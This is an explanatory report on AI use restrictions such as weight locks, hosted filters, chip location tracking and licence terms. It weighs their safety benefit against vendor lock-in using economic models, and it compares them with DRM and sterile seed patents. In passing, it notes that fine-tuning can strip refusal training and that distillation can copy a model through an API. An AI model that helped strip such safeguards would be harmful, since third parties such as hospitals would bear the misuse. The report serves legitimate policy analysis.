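# Built-in Limits on AI Use: Safety Measure or Commercial Lock-in?

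## What built-in limits on AI are, and why their purpose is disputed

A built-in use restriction is a feature that a maker puts into a product to stop or degrade some uses, either after the sale or while the service runs. For example, some printers reject other companies' ink, and some film files play only on approved devices. Companies that sell artificial intelligence also build in limits, which can stop a customer from copying a model, training it further, using its answers to train a competing model, or running it somewhere the company has not approved. The companies often give safety as the reason, but many of these limits also protect their income, and an outsider usually has no direct way to tell which purpose a given limit serves.

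### The basic terms

An AI model is a computer program that has learned from data how to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. What it has learned is stored in its weights, a very large array of numbers that training gradually adjusts. Training is expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying the finished weights costs about as much as copying any other large file.

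Many vendors therefore keep the weights on their own servers. Customers use the model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests and receive answers, but they never get a copy of the model. With an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, anyone can download, run and modify the weights. People often call such models "open source". *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) criticises this usage because many developers hold back the training data and code, without which nobody can rebuild the model from scratch. But someone who wants to change what a model does mainly needs the weights.

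Changing a finished model usually means fine-tuning it, which is further training on new data. A law firm might fine-tune a model for drafting, and a small language community might fine-tune one for its own language. Fine-tuning can also undo the training that made the model refuse dangerous requests, either deliberately or by accident.

Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger model (the teacher). It requires only the teacher's answers, so a competitor can attempt it through an ordinary API account. Redeployment means running a model, or a product built on it, in a place or for a purpose the vendor has not approved.

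### Where a limit can sit

A limit can sit in the model's weights, in the hosted service, in the chip or in the contract.

One limit built into the weights comes from Apple researchers Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026). In *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, they replaced one component in every layer of an open-weight model with a deep stack of thin layers that computes nearly the same thing. Someone running the model can discard each intermediate result once the next layer has used it. Someone training it must store or recompute those results to work out how each weight should change, and a deeper stack produces more of them. In a test on a small model, matching the locked model's best fine-tuning result took at least 6.4 times as much computation with the lock as without it. The lock adds computation whether a clinic is adapting the model to its notes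 or someone is adapting it to write malware. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) describes the narrower aim of stopping later training from teaching a released model one chosen capability, while leaving the model otherwise useful.

A vendor has many more ways to limit use of a hosted service, since every request passes through its machines. Filters can screen inputs and outputs, and Llama Guard is a model built to do this. The vendor can then refuse a flagged request or send it to a less capable model, a practice known as fallback. It can also change the rules for every customer overnight. Customers may be unable to tell, and one of the disputes of 2026 concerned hidden limits in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A filter cannot stop a user who already has a model's weights from altering them.

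Chips have carried limits for some time. Wuebbling (2021), in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, a post on Nvidia's blog, announced that the software for a new gaming card would detect mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and cut the mining speed by about half. TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060* quotes an Nvidia spokesman who said that a "secure handshake" between the software, the chip and its firmware prevented the limit's removal.

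The current argument over AI chips is about location. The Chip Security Act, a bill meant to stop smuggling to China, passed a committee of the US House of Representatives in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Its strictest option would have a chip signal its location whenever it comes online. Nvidia already offers software that can show where its chips are, but customers have to opt in, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*. Tracking becomes a use restriction only if the chip stops working in the wrong place. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware that could make this happen, using a second processor, sealed in with the AI chip, that can enforce rules on it. This is still mostly a proposal, and *Hardware-Level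 Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an assessment that put on-chip mechanisms at "low technological readiness", with no working prototypes.

Limits on AI use can also be set by contract. Meta's licence for its open-weight models prohibited military use, but nothing in the downloaded files prevented it, and Chinese military researchers allegedly used the models anyway. Özcan and colleagues cite this episode as evidence of how little such terms can enforce.

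Limits built into the weights, the service or the chip take effect without a court. The maker decides what to block, and a customer who thinks the block is unjustified has to sue, find a way around it or accept it. To enforce a contract, the vendor has to discover the breach, find the person responsible and persuade a judge. That makes contracts weak against a determined misuser, especially one abroad, but it also lets someone other than the vendor consider whether the clause is lawful. The difference is smaller for hosted services, where a vendor can enforce its terms by closing an account and leave the customer to complain afterwards.

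### Lock-in and rent

Lock-in occurs when leaving a supplier costs the customer so much that the supplier can charge more or offer less. Suppose a company pays an AI vendor $10,000 a month, and a rival offers an equally good model for $8,000. To switch, the company must redo its fine-tuning, rewrite the software around the model and retest everything, at a one-off cost of $60,000. If it plans two years ahead, switching would save only $48,000, so it stays. The vendor could raise its price to almost $10,500 a month before leaving became worthwhile.

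Rent is income above what a seller would earn if customers could freely turn to rivals. If free competition would produce a price of $8,000, the vendor in this example collects a rent of $2,000 a month. A built-in limit could add to that rent by raising the $60,000. For example, a vendor could raise that figure by letting customers fine-tune a model on its servers but not take the tuned weights elsewhere, or by forbidding them to train a replacement on the answers they have paid for.

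A limit can also produce rent without lock-in. If a ban on distillation keeps a cheap competitor from appearing, even customers who are free to switch have fewer alternatives. None of this proves wrongdoing. A company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model has to recover the money, and patent law deliberately grants inventors a temporary rent. The complaint against some AI limits is that the vendor collects a rent in the name of safety without anyone having decided that it should.

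### One limit, two purposes

The clearest evidence that safety and income can share a mechanism comes from a family of techniques that researchers call non-transferable learning. Hong, Xiang and Liu (2025), in *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning*, survey the field. Ordinary training reduces a model's error on some set of data. Non-transferable learning adds a second term, so that training minimises

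*error on permitted data − λ × error on forbidden data*

where λ is a number that sets how strongly the forbidden part counts. Because of the minus sign, training pushes the model to do well on the permitted data and badly on the rest.

The method's purpose depends on which data the developer puts in the permitted and forbidden sets. To protect intellectual property, the developer can permit data carrying a secret mark known only to the owner and authorised users, and forbid the same inputs without the mark. The model then works for those users and gives nearly random answers to everyone else. If the permitted data are examples of safe behaviour and the forbidden data are harmful material, the method defends against fine-tuning for harm. Hong and colleagues observe that all the existing approaches can serve this second purpose. An outsider who found the mathematics in a vendor's product could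 not tell from it why the vendor had put it there.

Nvidia's mining limit is a retail example of the same thing. Wuebbling presented it as a way to get cards to gamers, who were competing with miners for them. In the same post, he announced a separate line of cards for professional mining, without display outputs. Gamers may well have benefited, but the limit also split one market into two, gave miners a reason to buy the new line, and made it hard to resell retired mining cards as cheap alternatives to new gaming cards.

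Why a vendor imposed a limit and what the limit does are separate questions. A vendor that cared only about revenue might still impose a limit that keeps a dangerous capability away from people who would use it, and a sincere safety team might build one that prevents very little harm and locks in every customer. Evidence about motive comes from documents, timing and the exemptions a vendor grants itself, while evidence about effects comes from measuring harms, prices and how often customers switch. Economic theory offers some signs that help to distinguish safety from rent, but these are features of a product and its market and do not reveal the vendor's motive.

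Vendors' public statements are a poor guide to either question, and also to what is technically possible. The trade association to which Nvidia belongs called the Chip Security Act's tracking rules "potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). This is only Foster's recollection; he has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The case also shows that a seller's interest can lie in fewer limits as well as in more, since here the government wants the limit and the industry resists it.

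### Legitimacy and adoption

A limit is legitimate, as the term is used here, when the people it affects accept both that it is justified and that its maker has the right to impose it. These are separate judgments, since a researcher might agree that nobody should fine-tune a model to design pathogens but still object to a private company deciding alone what counts as pathogen research. The people affected also include many who aren't customers, such as the possible victims of misuse.

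Bengio and colleagues define adoption as people or organisations starting to use a technology in their operations or daily practices. Sales, subscriptions and downloads measure adoption. For instance, Özcan and colleagues found that five of the ten most downloaded text-generating models in July 2025 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old.

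Strong sales of a restricted product are weak evidence that customers approve of the restriction. Customers put up with limits they resent when every alternative is worse, and lock-in keeps them paying despite their resentment. Equally, someone can think a limit entirely reasonable and still buy the unrestricted product because it is cheaper. Finding out whether people consider a limit legitimate requires asking them, or looking at how they object when they have the chance, and even then it matters whether they knew the limit existed.

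### Three earlier cases, and where the comparison fails

Others defended limits on grounds other than profit before AI vendors did. In 1998 the US Department of Agriculture and a cotton-seed company obtained a patent on a genetic use restriction technology (GURT), a modification that makes a crop's saved seed sterile. Defenders argued that it would keep engineered genes from spreading to other fields and wild plants, while opponents pointed out that farmers would have to buy new seed every year. Of the three cases, this one is the closest to AI in one respect, because the claimed danger falls on third parties. However, a person who wants to remove a safeguard from a model will try another method when the first fails, while pollen does not adapt. Copies of a model's weights can also spread as fast as people download them, rather than one harvest at a time.

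Record companies, film studios and game publishers have used digital rights management (DRM), software or hardware that controls how a buyer may copy or use a file. They said it protected artists' rights, while critics said it punished honest buyers and tied them to one seller's devices. The comparison with limits on AI is weakest on harm. Copying a song deprives its owner of a sale at worst, but a model copied without its safeguards could help someone attack a hospital's computers or make a biological weapon, and the victims would have had no part in the transaction. We can therefore learn something from music about how buyers respond to restrictions, but hardly anything about whether removing them from an AI model is safe.

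Some makers of phones, cars and tractors use software that rejects unapproved parts or keeps diagnostic tools from independent mechanics. They cite battery fires, data security and emissions rules as reasons. The mechanics reply that these locks give makers control of the aftermarket, the trade in parts and repairs for products already sold. A bad repair can injure a bystander, but each one affects a single machine and investigators can count the injuries, whereas one altered AI model can reach any number of users. The worst harms that AI vendors cite have not happened yet, so there is no accident record to check, and Özcan and colleagues warn against treating that absence as proof of safety.

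The difference in scale does not justify every limit on every model. The largest of those ten popular downloads was roughly 400 times the size of the smallest, and a small, weak model may be no more dangerous to strangers than a song. Bengio and colleagues discuss "marginal risk", the danger a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already make possible. If an equally capable model without the restriction is already free to download, restricting one more prevents little harm, whatever it does for the vendor's income. In February 2026 they reported estimates that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones. If those estimates are right, a vendor's argument that a limit protects third parties is strongest when a model is new and weakens within months. They also caution that a series of releases, each adding only a little risk, can together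 add a great deal.

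## Economic theory of product locks

Economic theory can explain a built-in limit as either a safety measure or commercial lock-in. In the safety account, the limit prevents harm to people who had no part in the sale, while in the rent account it raises the seller's income by making it harder for customers to leave. The accounts lead to different predictions about what the limit covers, who escapes it and how much the seller reveals about it.

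### Harm to people outside the sale

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside a transaction. Suppose a criminal buys access to an AI model and uses it to break into a hospital's computers. The hospital and its patients bear the damage, so it doesn't affect what the criminal will pay or what the vendor earns. The sale can therefore harm other people far more than it benefits the criminal and the vendor. A limit that blocks the break-in corrects this externality, even though the buyer doesn't want the limit.

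Even when a limit is worth having, a vendor may have little reason to add it, since customers have little reason to pay extra to protect strangers. Courts could give the vendor a reason by making it pay for the damage, unless the damage exceeds everything the vendor owns. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines whether the leading AI developers are. The alternative is a safety rule set in advance. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) cites a 1984 paper by Shavell for the point that the choice between liability and safety rules depends on who has what information. An AI vendor usually knows its model better than a regulator does, which favours liability, but the worst harms may be larger than the vendor could pay for, which favours rules.

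Some harms do fall on the buyer, and the market then provides some incentive to prevent them. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider selling to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. Such mistakes damage the firms' reputations or lead to fines, so the firms will pay for safer AI. The provider still tends to invest too little in safety, because it must bargain over its fee and so captures only part of the benefit. A required minimum safety level raises investment, though a strict one cuts profits and may slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market. The analysis leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that accidents hurt the firms using the AI, so it describes an easier problem than the hospital's.

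The effect of a safety rule also depends on which company it covers. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a weak rule can reduce safety if it applies only to the firms that adapt a model. In the simplest version of the paper's model, with numbers chosen for illustration, a developer and an adapting firm share revenue equally, each unit of safety in the finished product brings in 2, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.5, for a total of 1.0. If a regulator requires the adapting firm to deliver at least 0.9, the developer can stop spending on safety, because the adapting firm will supply the whole 0.9 rather than leave the market. The developer's profit then rises from 0.75 to 0.9, while the product's safety falls from 1.0 to 0.9.

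Tsoy does not find this effect and attributes it to the earlier model's simpler costs and lack of competition among the adapting firms. If the effect is real, it supports putting some safety duties on the developer, but it does not show that any particular lock is a good way to carry them out.

### Income from customers who cannot easily leave

The rent account starts from lock-in, for which Burnat and Davidson cite Klemperer (1995). They credit Farrell and Shapiro (1988) with the pattern in which sellers compete hard for new customers, at a loss if necessary, and recover the money once those customers are committed.

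*The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) applies this pattern to AI providers that sell both access to a model and their own applications. Such a provider can serve rival developers well until they have built their products on its model, and then let the service deteriorate until they are only just willing to stay. A developer that could earn $100,000 with another provider but would have to spend $30,000 to switch will accept service that leaves it earning $70,000.

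Buyers who foresaw the later rent would demand a discount at the start. If competition for new customers were strong enough, the discount would equal that rent, and the lock would change when people pay but not how much. The rent account therefore depends on buyers being unable to work out the lifetime cost of a product, an argument that the US Supreme Court took seriously in a 1992 case about Kodak copiers. AI customers would find that cost hard to work out because they don't know how much they will use the model, what its price will be next year or which of their requests a future filter will block.

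A limit on copying can also let a vendor charge customers according to how much they use a product. Suppose a hobbyist would pay $20 for a model and a company would pay $1,000. A vendor that sells copies at a single price earns the most by charging $1,000 and losing the hobbyist. If it instead prevents copying and charges a cent per request, the hobbyist pays $20 for 2,000 requests and the company pays $1,000 for 100,000. Under this arrangement, which economists call price discrimination, the vendor earns more and the hobbyist gets to use the model. But metering can also let a vendor charge everyone more without serving anyone new. Because either outcome is possible, a lock that raises the vendor's income does not necessarily leave customers worse off.

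This account fails if customers can easily switch vendors. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) describes developers who can choose among several equally capable American models or use cheap open Chinese ones. But it also reports that three vendors receive almost 90% of business spending on AI models, and that all three reserve the right to cut off competitors. A customer who leaves one vendor may therefore face the same clause at the next.

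Lock-in can make a product less safe as well as more expensive. In Burnat and Davidson's model, customers who cannot credibly threaten to leave gain little from monitoring the vendor, so they monitor less. The vendor is then less likely to be caught and spends less on preventing harm. With the illustrative inputs they chose, the chance of harm is 37% when leaving is expensive and nobody audits the vendor independently. Cheaper switching lowers it to 27%, and adding strong independent audits lowers it to zero. Sufficiently strong audits work no matter how locked in the customer is. The mechanism is a problem for any vendor that defends lock-in as a safety measure.

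### A worked example

Suppose a vendor lets customers fine-tune a model on its servers but does not let them export the tuned model. A rival offers an equally good model, with similar restrictions, for $80 a year. Switching would cost a customer $30 to redo the fine-tuning. The vendor can therefore charge up to $110 for the year before a customer who looks one year ahead would leave.

Suppose also that one customer in 10,000 misuses the model each year and does $5 million of damage to outsiders. That comes to an average of $500 per customer. The limit costs each honest customer $40 in work they can no longer do. Whether the limit is worthwhile depends on how much of the damage it prevents.

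| Per customer, per year | Limit halves the harm | Limit cuts the harm by 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented | $250 | $10 |
| Cost to honest customers | $40 | $40 |
| Net effect on everyone | $210 gain | $30 loss |
| Extra the vendor can charge | $30 | $30 |

The last row is the same in both columns because the $30 does not depend on how many hospitals the limit protects. It moves from customers to the vendor, so it doesn't change the net effect. We therefore can't tell whether the limit is worth having from a vendor's eagerness to impose it. The vendor's profit isn't a reason to reject the limit either, since everyone together is $210 better off in the left-hand column.

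The vendor can charge $110 only if its rival has similar restrictions. If the rival had none, customers would want $40 off to compensate for the lost work, and the vendor could charge only $70, less than the $80 it could charge with no lock. It would then have a financial reason to drop the limit even if the limit halved the harm. This is the underprovision that the externality account predicts, and it is why a vendor that wants to be careful may ask for rules that bind its rivals too.

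The limit breaks even when it prevents 8% of the harm, because 8% of $500 is $40. That 8% must be net of any harm that blocked misusers go on to do with other models. If 96% of them switch to another model and do the same damage, a limit that halves misuse of this product reduces total harm by only 2%. That is below the break-even point, so the same software then belongs in the right-hand column.

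### Whether protected income pays for research

Vendors respond to the rent account by arguing that the income pays for the next AI model. Economists have used similar reasoning to forecast how sterile seed would affect crop yields. Besanson formalises the argument. If a provider invests more when it can favour its own products, the best rule lies somewhere between requiring perfectly equal treatment and having no rule, but Besanson's model does not determine where.

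Rules against distillation are a good case for examining the reply because one of their most direct effects is to protect vendors' income. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (Sen, Wu and Ziani, 2026) models an established vendor and a newcomer that buys the vendor's outputs at the ordinary price and trains on them. Training on more outputs improves the copy, with diminishing returns, but the copy never equals the original. Users differ in how much they care about quality, and each chooses the model whose value to them most exceeds its price, or buys neither.

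They plot a case in which the original has a quality of 1 and a price of 0.6, and the copy has a quality of 0.5 and a price of 0.15. Their formulas give the vendor 10% of users, compared with 40% if it were alone at the same price. The share of people using neither model falls from 60% to 30%, and users' combined gain rises by more than half. A ban would reverse these changes. If distillation becomes easier to detect as a newcomer does more of it, some finite penalty always deters it completely, and the vendor can then charge a monopoly price.

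Sen and colleagues also consider a milder defence, in which the vendor undercuts the copy with its own small, cheap model. This preserves more of the benefit of competition for users, but is profitable only if the new sales cover the cost of launching the model. Two omissions in the analysis favour distillation. It holds the original's quality fixed, so it doesn't count research that the vendor abandons because of lost income, and it leaves out any danger from copies that lack the original's safeguards.

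Vendors can also protect income by withholding the tools and information that make a model easy to adapt. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, study a developer whose openness helps customers build on its model now but also makes a rival's model easier to adopt later. Over time, customers gain know-how that works only with the first developer's model. If this know-how is worth little, the developer opens up fully, charges a high fee and accepts that the customer will leave. Once it is worth somewhat more, keeping the customer becomes profitable, so the developer restricts openness to discourage switching. In one plotted case, openness falls by about four-fifths at that point. The analysis includes no safety risks, so a developer can have ample commercial reason to restrict access without them.

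Xu and colleagues find that when know-how matters a great deal, a government that forces developers to open up can leave developers, customers and users worse off in total. Without such a rule, the developer charges a low fee so that customers will use the model heavily and grow attached to it. Compulsory openness makes customers so likely to leave that the developer stops trying to keep them and raises the fee. The result depends on know-how that doesn't transfer between models, and it can disappear when customers can take their experience with them.

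Neither model includes research spending, so neither can be used to determine how much research a lock pays for. A vendor that defends a lock by saying it funds research has accepted that the limit produces a rent and is arguing that the rent is well spent. That argument needs evidence about research budgets rather than about misuse.

### Signs that separate the two accounts

The worked example used figures that no outsider has. Nobody knows the harm per customer to within a factor of ten, and vendors do not publish what it costs their customers to leave. Outsiders can more easily observe features that a limit would have under one explanation but not the other. Six of these features are worth checking, though each can mislead.

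A safety limit should cover only the requests, customers or capabilities that cause harm. A ban on building competing products is broader, because it also covers harmless products such as a rival's spelling checker. However, danger and commercial value tend to rise together. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) treats openness as a single scale on which a developer chooses the most profitable point. The developer generally closes its model as the model gets stronger, because a strong model earns subscriptions without outside firms to improve it. The safety and commercial explanations therefore both predict tight limits on the most capable models. A broad limit can also be a sincere safety measure if the vendor cannot reliably tell dangerous requests from harmless ones.

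Payment alone should not remove a safety limit, because criminals can pay too. If customers can pay to have a limit removed, the vendor is probably using it to separate those who will pay more from those who won't. But the fee may cover the cost of vetting, so judging the limit requires knowing what the fee pays for. If checking an applicant's identity and laboratory costs $200, then charging $200 for unrestricted access is part of the safety measure, while charging $2,000 with no check is simply selling the dangerous capability.

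If a capability is too dangerous for customers, the vendor and its partners should have to justify using it too. An exemption for the vendor's own products suggests that the limit serves to earn rent. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) describes how Anthropic, which sold its own coding tool, cut off the coding start-up Windsurf in 2025 after reports that its competitor OpenAI would buy it. Anthropic's chief science officer openly gave an ordinary commercial reason, saying that it would be "odd" to sell its Claude models to OpenAI.

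Some exemptions make sense, however. A vendor must run the unrestricted model to test its safeguards, and people who defend computer networks may need the same capability that attackers want. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, to about a dozen partners. Besanson would presume such a programme legitimate if the vendor publishes its reasons, admits everyone with a comparable need, including competitors, and states what would lead to wider release. By Besanson's account, Anthropic met these conditions, and its partners included its competitors Google and Microsoft.

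Holding every company to the same safety standard can protect established companies by keeping newcomers out, even though it is safer than letting newcomers meet a weaker one. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) assumes that safety training reduces a model's performance, and that an established company faces stricter safety demands than a newcomer because the public and regulators watch it more closely. The newcomer can then compete with much less data. With settings based on language models, halving the gap between the two standards means the newcomer needs about eight times as much data, and the multiple grows as the gap closes. These results come from a simple statistical model.

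A limit is harder to defend on safety grounds when a milder measure would do the same job. Suppose the vendor in the worked example could also halve the harm by checking only its riskiest customers, at a cost of $5 per customer. The net gain would be $245 instead of $210. The $40 limit is still better than nothing, but it wastes $35 per customer, and the $30 of lock-in income would explain why the vendor prefers it. This comparison misleads when the milder measure fails in practice. Attackers adapt, and a check that stops them in a trial may fail within a month. The comparison can also mislead in the vendor's favour, because a company that profits from a lock has little reason to develop a substitute and may truthfully report that none exists.

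Outsiders should be able to test whether a safety limit prevents harm. If a vendor refuses all testing, the public has to take the most important number in the example on trust. A vendor may have a sound reason to refuse public testing, since details of what a filter catches would help someone trying to get past it. That reason is much weaker for refusing auditors who keep the results confidential. Passing a test can also prove little if the test only checks that a limit works as designed, because a printer that rejects other companies' ink would pass too.

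Disclosure matters because buyers cannot account for hidden limits when they compare prices. A vendor may have good reason to keep a limit's exact triggers secret, but it loses the benefit of the doubt if it conceals that the limit exists. However, disclosing a limit is not evidence that its purpose is safety. Brookings, for example, quotes bans on building competing models from the published terms of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

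A vendor that knows what outsiders look for can also supply the signs that are easy to produce and skip the harder ones. In Burnat and Davidson's model, the vendor makes itself exactly as open to inspection as its customers' purchasing rules require, and does less to prevent harm than would be best for society. Giving up an exemption for its own products, or admitting testers it did not choose, is better evidence than publishing a rationale, which is almost no burden, because it can require a considerable sacrifice from the vendor.

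## Sterile seeds and the international moratorium

The US Department of Agriculture shared the 1998 patent on sterile seed with Delta and Pine Land, a large American cotton-seed company. Sterility offered both a safety benefit and a captive market. Critics called the invention "Terminator", while its inventors called it the Technology Protection System.

No company ever sold the seeds, so nobody has measured how much spread they would have prevented or what they would have cost farmers. But governments, companies and farmers' groups left a long public record of arguing about whether to allow them. The objections are useful evidence about legitimacy because they show which uses people would not accept and why, though they don't show how many farmers would have bought the seeds.

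### How the patented system worked

A gene has a coding part, which specifies a protein, and a promoter, a stretch of DNA that switches the gene on at particular times and in particular tissues. The patent itself, *Control of plant gene expression* by Oliver, Quisenberry and colleagues, describes joining a gene for a toxin to a cotton promoter that is active only in the last stages of seed development. The toxin comes from the soapwort plant and stops cells from making proteins. A plant with this combination would grow normally and fill its seeds, but the embryos would die as the seeds ripened.

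Such a plant is useless to a seed company on its own, because the company has to multiply its stock over several generations before it has enough to sell. The inventors therefore put another piece of DNA, the blocking sequence, between the promoter and the toxin gene. While the blocking sequence is there, the toxin gene stays off and the seeds are fertile.

Two more genes control when the block comes out. One makes a recombinase, an enzyme that recognises a marker at each end of the block and cuts out everything between the two markers. The other makes a repressor, a protein that keeps the recombinase gene switched off. The antibiotic tetracycline disables the repressor.

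Just before sale, the company treats its seed with tetracycline. The seed's cells then make recombinase, which removes the block and connects the promoter to the toxin gene. The promoter is still inactive, so the farmer's seed sprouts and the crop grows. Months later, the promoter switches on inside the new seeds and the toxin kills their embryos.

| Stage | Blocking sequence | Toxin gene | Can the seeds sprout? |
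|---|---|---|---|
| Company multiplies its stock | In place | Off | Yes |
| Company treats seed for sale | Cut out | Connected but inactive | Yes |
| Farmer's crop ripens | Gone | On in the new seeds | No |

Oliver and colleagues recommend using the repressor gene itself as the block. Cutting out the block then also destroys the repressor, which makes a later failure less likely. The chemical company Zeneca patented the opposite design, in which the breeder would apply a chemical in every generation to keep the seeds fertile and stop applying it before selling them.

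The most detailed early assessment came from the Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 treaty on protecting species and genetic variety. Its *Consequences of the Use of the New Technology* (1999) contains an expert paper by Richard Jefferson and four co-authors. They thought this version was unlikely to be reliable or cheap enough to sell until better ways of controlling genes became available. Recombinases of the time cut only about 90–95% of their targets. At that rate, 500 to 1,000 of every 10,000 treated seeds would keep the block.

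Those seeds would grow into fertile plants, because fertility is the default in this design. A patient farmer could save and multiply their seed, and the modified genes could spread as freely as any other crop's. The fault would therefore weaken the lock both as copy protection and as containment. Jefferson and colleagues also judged that no chemical switch then known was suitable for commercial use, though they expected better ones within a few years.

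### Locking the seed or locking one trait

The patented system locked the whole seed. A company could instead lock only the trait it had added, such as insect resistance. In one design, the added gene would delete itself from the next generation unless the farmer applied a chemical. In another, the gene would stay in the plant but do nothing until the farmer bought an activator. Either way, saved seed would still sprout and grow as an ordinary crop.

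The difference matters because a modern variety contains much more than the seller's invention. Farmers and breeders selected its other characteristics over generations. If the seed is sterile, a farmer must pay again for all of them, including those that nobody owns. With an activator, the farmer pays only for the new trait. A farmer who found the trait disappointing could stop buying the activator and keep the seed. Jefferson and colleagues suggest that a seller could charge poor farmers less than rich ones, because the activator's price need not reflect what it costs to make.

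The trait lock is therefore a less restrictive way to earn a return on the invention. AI vendors can similarly choose to make all further training of a model expensive or try to block one dangerous capability. A trait lock would still make farmers depend on whoever sold the chemical, and a gene that escaped into other plants might respond to a related substance or a natural trigger. Neither kind of lock existed in working form in 1999, so Jefferson and colleagues could compare them only in theory.

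### The case for sterility as a safety measure

Pollen can carry a modified crop's genes to a neighbour's field or to wild relatives. If the sterility worked as intended, pollen would still spread, but the resulting seed would carry an active toxin gene and die, so the modified genes would go no further. Oliver and colleagues list preventing escape among the invention's uses, along with stopping stored grain from sprouting.

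The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Potential impacts of genetic use restriction technologies (GURTs) on agricultural biodiversity* (2002) includes a study in which the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) says containment would matter most where a crop's wild relatives grow and for crops engineered to produce drugs or vaccines. If a gene for a drug spread into food maize, people could eat the drug without having agreed to take it. Preventing that is a much stronger reason for a lock than protecting a seed company's sales.

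FAO's panel of ethics experts distinguished between these purposes in September 2000. The panel unanimously called terminator seeds "generally unethical", reasoning that it was unacceptable to sell seeds whose offspring a farmer could not use. But it said the same technology "might be justified" where modified crops could damage wild plant populations. Some organisations that FAO consulted rejected sterile seed even for containment.

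Containment would also have drawbacks for neighbouring farmers, who, unlike the buyers of sterile seed, would not have agreed to them. If a farmer saved seed from a field next to a sterile crop, pollen from that crop could fertilise some of the seed and stop it from sprouting. In rice and wheat this would usually affect well under 1% of seeds, but cross-pollination is much more common in canola. Jefferson and colleagues compared the likely damage to that from herbicide drifting over from the next field.

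The crops that companies were likely to choose indicate the lock's main purpose better than the patent's list of uses does. Jefferson and colleagues expected rice, wheat, cotton and soybeans to come first. Copy protection is attractive for these crops because farmers often replant them, but containment is less necessary because they mostly fertilise themselves. A company chiefly worried about escaping genes would have started with a crop like canola. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Potential impacts of genetic use restriction technologies (GURTs) on agricultural biodiversity* (2004), which contains FAO's revised study, makes the same distinction, with sterility probably serving to restrict use in self-pollinating crops and to contain genes in cross-pollinating ones.

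The earlier test of whether a limit covers the cases that cause harm suggests that the purpose here was income. This result does not show that sterility would have failed as containment in canola. Jefferson and colleagues thought the containment argument could have "substantial merit" but wanted greenhouse and field data before anyone relied on it.

A containment measure can also increase the activity it is meant to make safe. An expert group that the Convention convened in 2003 worried that if sterility seemed reliable, people would plant modified crops more widely and do less research into other ways of containing them. World Rainforest Movement's *UN Convention on Biological Diversity* describes industry representatives arguing in 2006 that they needed the technology to deal with contamination from genetically engineered trees. That would be a reasonable argument for planting the trees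 if sterility worked, but if it worked only 95% of the time, people might plant trees outdoors that they otherwise wouldn't have.

### Seed saving and dependence

The main objection was that sterile seed would stop farmers from saving seed to replant. ETC Group's *US Patent on New Genetic Technology Will Prevent Farmers from Saving Seed* (1998), an early statement by campaigners, pointed out that the patent covered plants of all species, whether conventionally bred or genetically engineered. Later that year CGIAR, a network of public agricultural research centres, decided not to put any system designed to prevent germination into the crops it bred for poor farmers.

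FAO expected sterile seeds to affect some farmers more than others. It expected large commercial farms, many of which already bought seed every year, to cope well and perhaps benefit from new varieties. Farmers in remote areas would probably not buy the seeds. FAO considered the farmers between these extremes the most vulnerable, because they bought some commercial seed but often could not afford to replace it every season. They might have had to spend more on seed or go without the new varieties.

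Saved seed also lets farmers plant when a supplier goes bankrupt or a war closes the roads. Jefferson and colleagues considered dependence on a few suppliers possibly the greatest risk to food security from wide adoption of sterile seeds. FAO made a similar point about companies discontinuing a product line.

Many farmers improve local varieties by crossing them with purchased ones. They could not use sterile varieties this way, however good their traits were. If farmers replaced their own varieties with sterile ones, they would also lose plants that generations of selection had adapted to local conditions.

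Sterile seeds could harm farmers who did not choose them. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Report of the Ad Hoc Technical Expert Group Meeting* (2003) describes smallholders who plant grain sold as food because they have no seed and cannot afford any. If that grain came from a sterile crop, they could lose as much as their whole harvest. The same could happen if they planted grain from food aid. These farmers would not have seen the original seed bag or any warning on it.

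### The reply from hybrid seed

Defenders of sterile seed could point out that farmers already accepted something similar. Hybrid maize, a cross between two inbred lines, grows more vigorously than ordinary maize. Its next generation is uneven and yields much less, so farmers buy new seed each year. Farmers also grow seedless watermelons, which produce no usable seed, and neither crop caused much controversy.

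The comparison with hybrids shows that farmers don't reject a seed just because they have to buy it every year. It is a weaker defence of sterility, because the cross that raises a hybrid's yield also makes its saved seed perform worse. Sterility does not raise yield, so a sterile seed needs some other trait that farmers want. Seed saved from hybrids also still sprouts, so farmers can breed from it.

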